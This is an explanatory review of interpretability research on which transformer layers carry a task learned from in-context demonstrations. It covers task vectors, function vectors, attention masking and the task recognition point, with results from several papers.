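# In which layers do language models represent a task learned from examples in the prompt?

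## What is a task representation, and what does it mean to place it at a layer?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can continue with "Yellow". The two complete pairs are the demonstrations and "Corn" is the query. The prompt contains neither the word "colour" nor the right answer, so the model has to work out from the pairs which rule connects inputs to outputs (task inference) and then apply that rule to corn, using what it learned about corn in training.

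*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "in-context learning" more broadly, to mean that a model predicts later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. Work on task representations mostly uses the narrower sense of learning a specific task from examples in the prompt.

If a model infers the rule and applies it in separate steps, something inside the model has to carry the result of the first step to the second. A task representation is the part of the model's internal state that does this. It differs when the demonstrations show colours rather than, say, plurals, and it can make the model perform one task or the other. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are stacks of layers (28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 80 in the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion), so we can ask which layer the representation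 is at, though that question has more than one meaning.

### One prompt, followed through the layers

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word and symbol in the colour prompt is one token, there are ten of them, and the last is the third arrow. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. This vector is the token's hidden state at layer 0. Every layer then adds something to it. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, break down what layer $l$ adds to token $i$ into the outputs of the layer's parts:

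$$h_i^{l} - h_i^{l-1} = m_i^{l} + \sum_{k} a_{i,k}^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the token's hidden state once layer $l$ has run, $a_{i,k}^l$ is what the layer's $k$-th attention head contributes, and $m_i^l$ is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). This way of writing a transformer follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who call the running sum the residual stream.

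An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a set of weights over the current token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their hidden states, and adds a projection of that sum to the current token's state. (The weights come from dot products between a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each of these tokens. This query vector is unrelated to the query in the prompt.) An MLP works on one token at a time, so information about apples and limes can reach the final arrow only through heads. For this reason, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) searched for task information only in heads.

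Now take the final arrow, because the model computes the next word from its hidden state. At layer 0 that state is just the embedding of "→", the same vector as for the two earlier arrows (leaving aside the position vectors that some models add). It holds nothing about corn and nothing about colour. By the last layer, $L$, the same running sum has to favour "Yellow" over every other word in the vocabulary. The model computes this preference with its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $w_v$, the unembedding vector, for each vocabulary token $v$:

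$$z_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_N^{L})$$

Here $N$ is the last token, $z_v$ is the logit (score) of token $v$, and norm is a rescaling step that many papers omit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Between layer 0 and layer $L$, heads bring the last position either both "corn" and the rule, or an answer already computed from them at other positions.

A layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the running sum. As Elhage and colleagues stress, information that a layer has added stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Finding task information at layer 20 therefore does not mean that layer 20 added it, since an earlier layer, such as layer 8, may have done so.

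Two types of head recur in this literature. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. In copying, its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Together, the two heads complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B].

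In the colour prompt an induction head at the final arrow would put its weight on "Red" and "Green", the words that followed the earlier arrows, and raise their logits. That brings colour words to the place where the model needs one. It would still give the wrong answer, since there is no "Yellow" in the prompt to copy. (Olsson and colleagues hypothesise that similar heads also complete patterns whose parts are merely alike, which would stretch further than literal copying.)

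The logit formula has a variant that researchers use constantly. Apply the unembedding matrix to the hidden state after some intermediate layer $l$ instead of the last one,

$$z_v^{l} = w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_N^{l})$$

and the result is a ranking of the vocabulary at that depth. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a 2026 paper on character counting, spells out the normalisation step that the formula needs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives a neat reading of the formula: the final state is the state at layer $l$ plus everything later layers add, and the logit lens sets all those later additions to zero.

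The lens can favour some vocabulary items over others at every layer but the last few, and it fails to give plausible predictions for some model families (BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). One reason for these faults is that a feature may take different forms at different layers, while the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer's form. *PatchLens* (2026) also cautions against reading too much into the rankings, because later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

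### Four questions inside one

The claim that a model represents the colour task at layer 14 of 32 could refer to where task information first enters the last token's hidden state, where an outside observer can read it out, where that state is enough to replace the demonstrations, or where later layers use it. Researchers test each of these with a different experimental method, and the four answers may differ.

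**Where is the information written?** Researchers answer this by tracing. Todd and colleagues first run a model on many correct prompts for a task $t$ and record the average output $\bar{a}^t$ of every attention head at the last token. They then run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the pairs no longer show a consistent rule, and replace the output of a single head with its recorded average. The effect of that head is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

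$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $f$ gives the model's output probabilities and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives each head one number, and since each head belongs to a layer, the heads with large effects mark a depth. The baseline is not perfectly clean, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can sometimes guess a task even from wrong answers. Tracing cannot show where the model first computed the information, since a head that delivers it to the last token may only be moving what earlier layers had already assembled at the tokens of the demonstrations.

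One way to locate a task representation is probing, which means training a small classifier to identify the task from a layer's hidden states. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear decoder for each combination of layer and token to predict which task the prompt demonstrated, and tests it on a held-out quarter of the examples. A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. For example, at the token "Red", a decoder could tell a colour prompt from a plurals prompt because "Red" is a colour word, even if no layer had inferred a rule. The paper therefore distinguishes task identity that a decoder can read from "transferrable" representations, which restore the task when inserted into another run of the model.

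**Where is it sufficient?** Testing this takes injection: adding a vector to a hidden state at a chosen layer, or overwriting the state with it, and letting the remaining layers run. Hendel and colleagues treat the model as two parts. The first $L$ layers (here $L$ is a cut-off that the experimenter chooses, no longer the total) turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$. In symbols,

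$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S)), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

with $T$ the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ the learning part and $f$ the part that applies the rule.

An ordinary run doesn't guarantee this division. The early layers can attend to the query, so $\theta$ might already contain "Yellow", and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so they might not need $\theta$. To rule out both possibilities, the experiment takes the final arrow's hidden state from a prompt that ends in a dummy query, "Plum", and overwrites the arrow's state at the same layer in a run on "Corn →" alone. If the model then produces "Yellow", the vector has supplied the task information that the demonstrations would have provided. Such a vector is called a task vector. Todd and colleagues build a related vector, the function vector, by summing the average outputs of the heads that tracing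 picks out. Injection cannot show that an ordinary run, with the demonstrations in place, depends on the injected vector at that layer.

A failed injection is also hard to interpret, because the vector may contain the whole task but have no effect if the layers that would apply it come before the layer where the experimenter inserted it.

Attention masking gives partial evidence about where later layers use a task representation. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) add a term $m(j, u)$ to an attention head's score for token $j$. The term is $-\infty$ if the token belongs to the masked context $u$ and 0 otherwise, so the softmax gives masked tokens a weight of exactly zero. They apply the mask from layer $\ell$ through the last layer, and repeat the run with $\ell$ one layer higher each time. Once masking no longer hurts performance,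 the layers from $\ell$ upward must be using information already present at the query's own tokens. The depth at which this happens is the task recognition point.

Such a plateau could also occur because the model no longer needs to attend to anything in the input by that depth. Sia and colleagues therefore ran a separate control that masked the whole input, including the sentence to be translated. Masking cannot show which of the remaining layers apply the task, or in what form the query's tokens represent it.

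Masking and injection both cut the later layers off from the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues note that, apart from differences in token positions, running the model without demonstrations is equivalent to blocking attention to them in the layers above the injection. But masking keeps all the information from the demonstrations that reached "Corn" and the arrow in the earlier layers, whereas injection carries over only a single vector, taken from a run with a different query. Injection is therefore the harsher test, and there is no reason to expect both methods to give the same layer number.

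All four methods require choosing a position in the text as well as a layer. Most claims about layers concern the last token before the answer and don't apply to the hidden states of the demonstrations.

### Terms that change meaning between papers

"Task recognition" is the most confusing term. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced it, along with "task learning", in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In their usage, a model recognises a task when it uses the inputs and answers, but not how they are paired, to identify the mapping, and then relies on what it learned in training. For example, film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if the labels are scrambled. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

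Sia and colleagues use "task recognition" differently, to mean the stage in the layers by which the model has located the task. Yang and colleagues borrow the pair of terms from Pan and colleagues but narrow the first to identifying the set of possible answer words. A model that recognises sentiment classification in Pan and colleagues' sense can label a glowing review "positive" from its training alone, but one that has only made "positive" and "negative" more likely than all other words has no basis yet for choosing between them. Label-set recognition is a less confusing name for what Yang and colleagues describe.

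"Task subspace" has two meanings as well, and they come from groups with confusingly similar names. For Yang and colleagues it is the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of the answer words, so a better name is label subspace. (Label alignment, in turn, is the degree to which hidden states of different classes separate along the directions of those vectors.) Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, start instead from one vector $\theta_k$ for each task $k$, defined as the average hidden state under that task minus the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long context. Their task subspace is the span of the differences between these vectors:

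$$\mathcal{T} = \mathrm{span}(\theta_2 - \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K - \theta_1)$$

Replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with "favourable" and "unfavourable", an example from Yang and colleagues, changes the unembedding vectors but not the task. They expect the related words to fall in much the same subspace, but that is a claim about how models encode meaning and does not follow from the definition. Two different tasks that both take "yes" and "no" as answers have exactly the same label subspace, but can still have different task vectors. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) also uses the term "subspace" for task information, but there it refers to a region of hidden-state space, which is closer to the usage of Yan and colleagues.

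Even the term "task vector" has more than one meaning. Some researchers use it for a direction in the space of a model's weights, and others for a vector in its hidden states. Yan and colleagues complain that the hidden-state versions also differ from paper to paper, which sometimes leads to contradictory results.

### Relative depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparing layers across models requires relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, Todd and colleagues inject their vectors at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. These layers have similar relative depths of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.33.

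The words "early", "middle" and "late" are most useful as names for the first, second and last third of the network, though few papers define them. Those three injection depths fall on either side of the line between early and middle, and Todd and colleagues' term for the region, "early-middle", is about as precise as the words allow. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which changes the relative depth by nearly 0.04 in a 28-layer model. Relative depth is also only a convention, because nothing in the architecture guarantees that layers a third of the way up a 28-layer network and an 80-layer network do the same work.

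## At which layers can a task vector replace the demonstrations?

The idea that a language model represents a newly learned task in its early-to-middle layers comes largely from two 2023 preprints, one by Hendel and colleagues and one by Todd and colleagues. Both groups took a vector from a model that had read demonstrations, put it into a run without demonstrations, and measured how often the model still did the task. They repeated this layer by layer. In both papers, the vector worked well at early or middle layers and badly at late ones. These results show where inserting the vector works, which may not be where the model represents the task.

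### Overwriting the final arrow

Hendel and colleagues used the two-run procedure from the previous section: they saved the final arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ of a prompt ending in the dummy query "Plum", then wrote it over the arrow's state at the same layer in a run on "Corn →" alone. (They also tried to keep the query out of the vector by blocking attention to it in the first run, but this performed poorly.)

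They tried a range of values of $L$ on a development set and used the layer with the best accuracy for their main results, which therefore don't show how well a typical layer works.

The experiments used 18 tasks of four kinds: algorithmic (such as giving the next letter of the alphabet), translation (French to English), linguistic (singular to plural) and factual (country to capital). Every answer is a single token. The seven models were Meta's open LaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and the open Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

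The three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers, but all did best with the vector at a similar intermediate layer number, and the curves for GPT-J and Pythia look much the same. The same layer number is at a smaller relative depth in a model with more layers. Layer 14, for example, is 44% of the way up LLaMA 7B but only 23% of the way up LLaMA 30B.

At the best layer, the patched runs kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%. LLaMA 13B's published accuracies on the 18 tasks average 0.87 with demonstrations, 0.79 with the vector and 0.15 with neither.

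Individual results vary a good deal around those averages. For countries and capitals, LLaMA 13B scored 0.84 with the vector and 0.86 with demonstrations. Pythia 2.8B, translating from English to Spanish, scored only 0.26 with the vector, compared with 0.76 with demonstrations. On the next-letter task, GPT-J did better with the vector (1.00) than with demonstrations (0.86). LLaMA 30B scored 0.98 with the vector at returning the first item of a list, but it scored 0.96 with neither the vector nor demonstrations, so that result doesn't show that the vector conveyed the task.

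To test whether the vector represents the task or just the particular pairs in the prompt, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. They also applied the logit lens to the French-to-English vector. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens include "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt, but the equivalent list for Pythia 12B consists mostly of single letters and common short words.

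In all these runs the vector had no competition, whereas in a normal prompt the upper layers might disregard the arrow's state and go back to the demonstrations. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and overwrote the arrow's state with a vector for a different task on the same inputs. (They do not name the model behind these figures.)

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task, after injection |
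|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the injected task. In the first row, the correct output for "a" is "b" under one task and "A" under the other, so the model can have followed its demonstrations in at most 23% of cases. This is good evidence that, at the chosen layer, the arrow's state matters more than anything the upper layers can still fetch from the demonstrations. The upper layers may still fetch something, and Hendel and colleagues suggest that the competing demonstrations may have somewhat lowered accuracy on the injected task.

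### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a vector close to Hendel's. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, then added the average to a prompt without demonstrations. Adding it at layer 12 of GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Demonstrations do far better, but the result suggested that the average contained the task along with a lot of other information, so they looked for a way to isolate the task information.

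They scored each attention head by its causal indirect effect (CIE), defined in the previous section. They computed the average outputs $\bar{a}^t$ over 100 prompts per task, each with ten correct demonstrations, and measured the CIE on 25 prompts per task with shuffled answers. A head's score is its average CIE over these shuffled prompts, across all tasks (18 for GPT-J).

Next they kept the heads with the highest scores. For GPT-J that meant 10 heads out of 448, because adding more brought little further gain on most tasks, and for the largest Llama 2 it meant 100 out of 5,120. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

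$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{t}$$

The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and for capitals differ only in those heads' average outputs. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raises the probability of the correct answer by only about 5 percentage points. Most of the selected heads are in the early-middle layers of GPT-J, and in GPT-NeoX they cluster between layers 10 and 20 of 44.

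Todd and colleagues test a function vector by adding it to the last token's hidden state, $h_\ell' = h_\ell + v_t$, which keeps the information about the query already in that state. Hendel's method replaces the state instead. The table gives average accuracies over six tasks (antonyms, capitalising a word, country capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals).

| Model | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector |
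|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that the vector recovered a little over half of what the demonstrations would have achieved. Including the other queries changes GPT-J's results very little. Adding the plain average of hidden states at the same layer gave 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference. On 34 further tasks, with no demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J reached 46.1% with function vectors and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%.

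The vectors also work in prompts laid out quite differently from the ones they came from. Across 20 other templates, again without demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it.

All of these figures come from injection at about a third of the model's depth, which Todd and colleagues chose because it "works well in practice". The table is therefore evidence that function vectors work, but it doesn't compare layers. In their separate sweep over layers, the vectors have the largest effect at early and middle layers. Accuracy then drops steeply, around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, and beyond that the vectors have almost no effect. The drop is sharpest in the largest models.

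Some tasks don't follow this pattern. In GPT-J, the vectors for a few tasks, including sentiment and synonyms, have little effect at any layer. For tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, such as picking the animal from a list of objects, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector hardly changes from layer to layer. An average over tasks can have a clear peak even if many of the tasks contribute nothing to it.

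### The same experiment on three thousand tasks

Nearly all of these tasks map a word or a short list to a single word. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) wanted to know whether the result also holds for the kinds of tasks people actually ask for. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers, and had a language model discard every instruction that could not support at least 30 different inputs with checkable outputs. Two Qwen models then wrote new input-output pairs for the remaining instructions. This produced 3,096 tasks with 30 pairs each, such as rewriting a sentence as a hyperbole or sorting topics into technology, business, travel and sports.

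The layer sweep covered a random 1,000 of these tasks and one model, Llama-3-8B. Tikhonov and colleagues used the same overwriting method as Hendel's group. Since many of the tasks have no single right answer, a language model graded the outputs from 0 to 10 for correctness and separately for format.

Average correctness peaked around layer 15 of 32, which fits the earlier work, but it stayed below 3 out of 10 at every layer. The peak is clear for instructions that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", while the curve is nearly flat for "edit" and "describe". On some of these tasks, a single vector worked nearly as well as demonstrations. With it, Llama-3-8B turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", just as it did with demonstrations. But when the task was to sort a banana, a pen and a shark by type, the model with the vector only listed the three words in different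 orders, whereas with demonstrations it labelled them as fruit, writing instrument and animal.

Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the vector sometimes led the model to choose a class without conveying what the classes meant.

Injection may fail partly because one vector at one position is not enough. Tikhonov and colleagues built a task in which the model reads a description of a car and writes its colour, city and model as a small JSON record (a standard text format with named fields). Over 100 such cases, the usual injection at the final arrow had practically no effect, and the average probability of the correct first field name was 0.00 with or without the vector. They then took hidden states from positions inside the last demonstration's record and inserted each one at the matching position in the new record, again at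 layer 15. This raised the probability of the correct first field name to 0.81, and that of the correct colour from 0.02 to 0.61.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives similar evidence for simpler tasks. Its test prompts still contained demonstrations, and replacing the state of every arrow in them, not just the last, improved accuracy in Llama-13B and Pythia-12B. The paper reports results only for each method's best layer, so it doesn't show whether using more positions changes which layer works best.

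The layer-15 result applies only to the final arrow, so a task that the arrow's state does not convey may still be present at other positions. Tikhonov and colleagues also warn that the best layer in Llama-3-8B may not be the best in other models, and that their automatic grader may be biased.

### Why the curve falls

These curves suggest that the task is represented in the early-to-middle layers, but they don't show that it is gone from the late ones.

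Inserting a vector above the layers that would apply it has no effect (see the previous section). The curve would therefore fall well before the top of a 32-layer model even if the state at the final arrow represented the task in every layer from 12 upward.

With Hendel's method, we can predict the results at both ends of the curve without running the experiment. At layer 0, the arrow has the same embedding in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing and accuracy is that of the bare query. At the last layer, only the final scoring of words remains, so the model answers the dummy query and outputs "Purple", for plum, whether the real query was corn or a tomato. If the method works at all, it must therefore work best at some intermediate layer, so only the exact position of the peak is informative.

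Overwriting the arrow's state also does more harm at later layers. By layer 20, for example, the state may already contain the information about corn that the model needs. The swap replaces it with whatever the arrow's state had accumulated about plums. The remaining layers then have to collect the information about corn again, and if the heads that normally do this are in layers before 20, the run fails even though the saved vector contains the rule.

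Function vectors don't have this problem, because adding a vector deletes nothing. They also give clearer evidence about late layers, because Todd and colleagues add the same vector at layer 60 of Llama 2 70B as at layer 26. Only the number of layers left to act on it differs, so the fall after layer 48 must come from what those layers can do with the vector. The fall is not evidence about whether an ordinary run still represents the task at layer 60.

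Todd and colleagues instead use the fall as evidence about how the vector works. If a function vector simply raised the scores of certain words, it should work as well at the last layer as anywhere else, because the running sum would carry it straight to the output. It doesn't, so they infer that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in the middle layers that finds the capital of a particular country. (How much of the effect the answer words explain is a separate question.) They contrast this with the vectors that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described in 2023, which do behave like simple additions to a word's representation. Those vectors have little or no effect in early layers and work best in late ones.

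Success at a low layer is also hard to interpret. The function vector for GPT-J works when Todd and colleagues add it at layer 9, but it sums the average outputs of ten heads, including one each at layers 8, 12 and 24. In an ordinary run, the heads above layer 9 have not yet produced their outputs at that point. The successful injection therefore shows that the layers above 9 can apply the task when the vector is added there, but not how much of the task GPT-J has computed by that depth on its own. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer instead of adding the sum at one layer. On most of the six tasks, GPT-J did about as well either way, so the method does not require adding the whole vector at a single layer.

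The layers where injection works best vary with the vector used, which we would not expect if injection curves located the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Its vectors are differences between average hidden states rather than sums of head outputs, and they work best at layers 2 to 8, well below the middle. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) injects vectors from two methods into the bottom, middle or top third of LLaMA 3's layers. Vectors from its own method, ATV, lose very little performance when injected into the bottom third alone, but those from an older method, ELICIT, do best in the top third. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that vectors trained by gradient descent still work to some extent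 at late layers of Llama 3.1 8B where extracted ones fail.

Hendel and colleagues and Tikhonov and colleagues both put the vector back in at the layer it came from, so their peaks do support the narrower claim that the task has reached the final arrow by the peak layer, at least for tasks where injection succeeds. When Llama-3-8B carries out a task using a state from layer 15, that state must have contained enough of the task for the layers above to apply it. The task may have arrived earlier. A weaker score at layer 8 could mean that the vector from that layer was still incomplete, or that it was in a form later layers couldn't fully use after the swap.

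Other methods are needed to find out what happens to the task in late layers, and Yan and colleagues have some evidence from small transformers that they trained themselves. In one experiment, the training sequences came from Markov chains, in which the current symbol alone fixes the probabilities of the next. Each chain has its own table of probabilities, and the model's task is to work out which table produced a sequence. At the end of a long sequence from one of three chains, the task and the current symbol together account for 99.5% of the variation in the hidden states of the last of the six layers. But the way they combine changes with depth. In the first layer, the task contributes nearly the same vector whatever the current symbol is, while in the last layer, about half of the explained variation depends on the particular pairing of task and symbol.

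A late state of that kind still contains the task, but no single vector could supply it, because the right addition would be different for every symbol. An injection experiment would fail there, and a hasty reader would conclude that only the middle layers represent the task. Late states aren't always like this, even in small models. When Yan and colleagues trained small models on rolls of biased dice, where the current symbol has no influence on the next, the task remained a separate direction up to the last layer.

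There is less evidence for pretrained models. Yan and colleagues tested twelve models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks from Todd's set. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, the hidden states fit the space spanned by the task vectors best in the middle layers. The poorer fit in later layers could mean that the representation of the task fades, or that these layers rewrite it in a form like the one in the Markov-chain models. Yan and colleagues leave open how the last layers re-encode it.

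## After which layer can the model stop attending to the demonstrations?

Injection works badly in late layers whether or not the task is still represented there. Sia and colleagues avoid this problem by masking attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onward. A mask that starts near the top of the network changes almost nothing, and one that starts at the bottom removes the demonstrations altogether. At some layer in between, the model no longer needs to attend to them.

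### One masked run

The task was translation between English and French, chosen because it is easy to tell whether a model has recognised it, since a model that hasn't tends to continue in the source language. Each prompt had five translated sentence pairs followed by a new sentence. The sentences were marked with "Q:" and "A:" because these labels don't reveal the task. Some prompts also had a written instruction. The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation.

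To hide the demonstrations, Sia and colleagues add the masking term $m(j, u)$ defined earlier to the attention scores, with the demonstrations as $u$.

Suppose the mask starts at layer 14 of LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, and the new sentence begins "After you become comfortable with formatting". In layers 1 to 13, every token of that sentence can attend to the five demonstration pairs, so attention heads can copy over whatever indicates that the answer should be in French. From layer 14 up, these tokens can attend only to the unmasked part of the prompt. The first French word the model produces becomes the next input token under the same mask, so it too can attend to the demonstrations only in layers 1 to 13. Sia and colleagues translate a whole test set this way and plot its BLEU score as one point on the curve, then repeat the procedure for every other starting layer.

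### Where the curve levels off

When the mask starts in the lowest layers, BLEU stays close to zero. Around the middle of the network, starting the mask slightly higher can raise BLEU by more than 20 points. After that, BLEU stays nearly flat at about the score of an unmasked run. Sia and colleagues interpret the steep rise as the layers where the model locates the task, and they call the start of the plateau the task recognition point.

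A later version of the work, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, NeurIPS 2024), added newer models and a second task, in which models write Python programs from descriptions. The table combines results from the two versions.

| Model | Task | Plateau starts at layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base and chat | French to English | about 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
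| LLaMA 7B, base and chat | English to French | about 18 of 32 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and Instruct | French to English | about 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and Instruct | English to French | about 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | 15–20 of 30 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | about 25 of 32 | 0.78 |
| StarCoder2 3B | Writing Python | 19 of 30 | 0.63 |

GPT-Neo does not fit the claim that models represent the task by the early-to-middle layers. Its curve climbs most steeply between layers 10 and 15, but the model keeps benefiting from the demonstrations until about layer 25, well into the last third. This may be partly because BLEU measures the quality of a translation as well as whether the model is translating at all, so the later gains could come from better French. Sia and colleagues have no explanation for the differences between models. Size is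 unlikely to explain them, since BLOOM 3B is about as large as GPT-Neo.

Even without GPT-Neo, this is evidence that the models represent the task in the middle layers rather than the early ones, since none of the plateaus starts in the first third of the network.

The plateau comes earlier for translation into English, which Sia and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English in the training data. An experiment by Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, supports this. They identified the attention heads in Gemma 3 12B that matter most for choosing the output language and switched off the top 1%. The model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, but when translating into English it still wrote English. A model that writes English by default needs less from the demonstrations. (The prompts in this experiment had a written instruction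 and no demonstrations, so the parallel is not exact.)

Chat training did not noticeably change the layer at which performance levelled off in either generation of Llama. Its main effect was to improve performance when the demonstrations were masked from an early layer and an instruction was left visible. The number of demonstrations had little effect on where GPT-Neo and BLOOM levelled off.

A visible instruction did move the plateau in those two models. They score nearly 0 BLEU with an instruction alone. But if the instruction stays visible while the mask covers the demonstrations, they reach their normal score at an earlier layer than they do without the instruction. The recognition point therefore depends partly on what the prompt contains besides the demonstrations.

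The results for writing code varied by model. StarCoder2, a family of models trained mainly on code, has a clear plateau, starting at layer 19 in the 3B model and at layers 20 to 23 in the 7B model. Llama 2 7B writes code poorly, and its curve rises too gradually to show a distinct recognition point. Sia and colleagues chose both tasks because a model is unlikely to learn them from the prompt, so their results concern recognising a familiar task rather than learning a new one.

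The plateau also has a practical use, since a model that no longer attends to the demonstrations need not process them in the remaining layers. With $n$ layers, a recognition point at layer $r$ and $k$ demonstrations, the saving is roughly

$$\frac{n - r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k + 1}$$

which for LLaMA 7B, with $r = 14$ and five demonstrations, comes to a little under half of the computation.

### Does the model still need the rest of the prompt?

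In a control experiment, Sia and colleagues masked the source sentence as well as the demonstrations, leaving visible only the words the model had already generated. In every model, this mask had to start at a much higher layer than a mask on the demonstrations to lower scores as little, and LLaMA 7B and GPT-Neo never regained their unmasked scores. Llama 3.1 8B did recover in the later version of the experiment, but only gradually as the mask started higher, and often not until a few layers from the top. So in some layers above the plateau, the model still needs the source sentence but not the demonstrations.

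In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that bring in the source sentence. They kept a correct translation fixed, replaced its source sentence with an unrelated one, and estimated how much each head at the end of the prompt contributed to the resulting drop in the translation's probability. The heads specific to translation were at layers 13 and 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layers 15 to 20 in Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. In Llama, information about the source sentence thus seems to reach the final token at about the depth where masking the demonstrations stops mattering.

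For tasks with short answers, a plateau is harder to interpret. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of countries, with one worked example in the prompt. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B answered about as well as usual when the replacement came after roughly layer 20 to 25. By that depth the models needed neither the example nor the question, so a plateau there would not be specific to the demonstrations. On single-digit addition, however, Llemma 7B, a mathematical model, fell to chance when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention from any layer upward.

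### Critical and redundant layers

Sia and colleagues also removed attention from one layer at a time, so that the layer's MLP worked directly on the previous layer's output. LLaMA 7B translated noticeably worse into French when the layer was between 15 and 18, which is also where its masking curve rises. GPT-Neo's scores fell much more, at about layers 10 to 15, where its curve is steepest. Removing attention from a single later layer had little effect, with scores close to normal from layer 15 up in GPT-Neo, from layer 20 in LLaMA 7B and from layer 26 in BLOOM.

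The overlap suggests that the critical layers are the ones that locate the task. However, removing all attention from a layer also cuts it off from the source sentence, and that could be why performance drops. GPT-Neo can do without attention in any one layer above 15, but it does worse if a mask hides the demonstrations from all of those layers. Presumably several of them can fetch the same information, so losing one does little harm.

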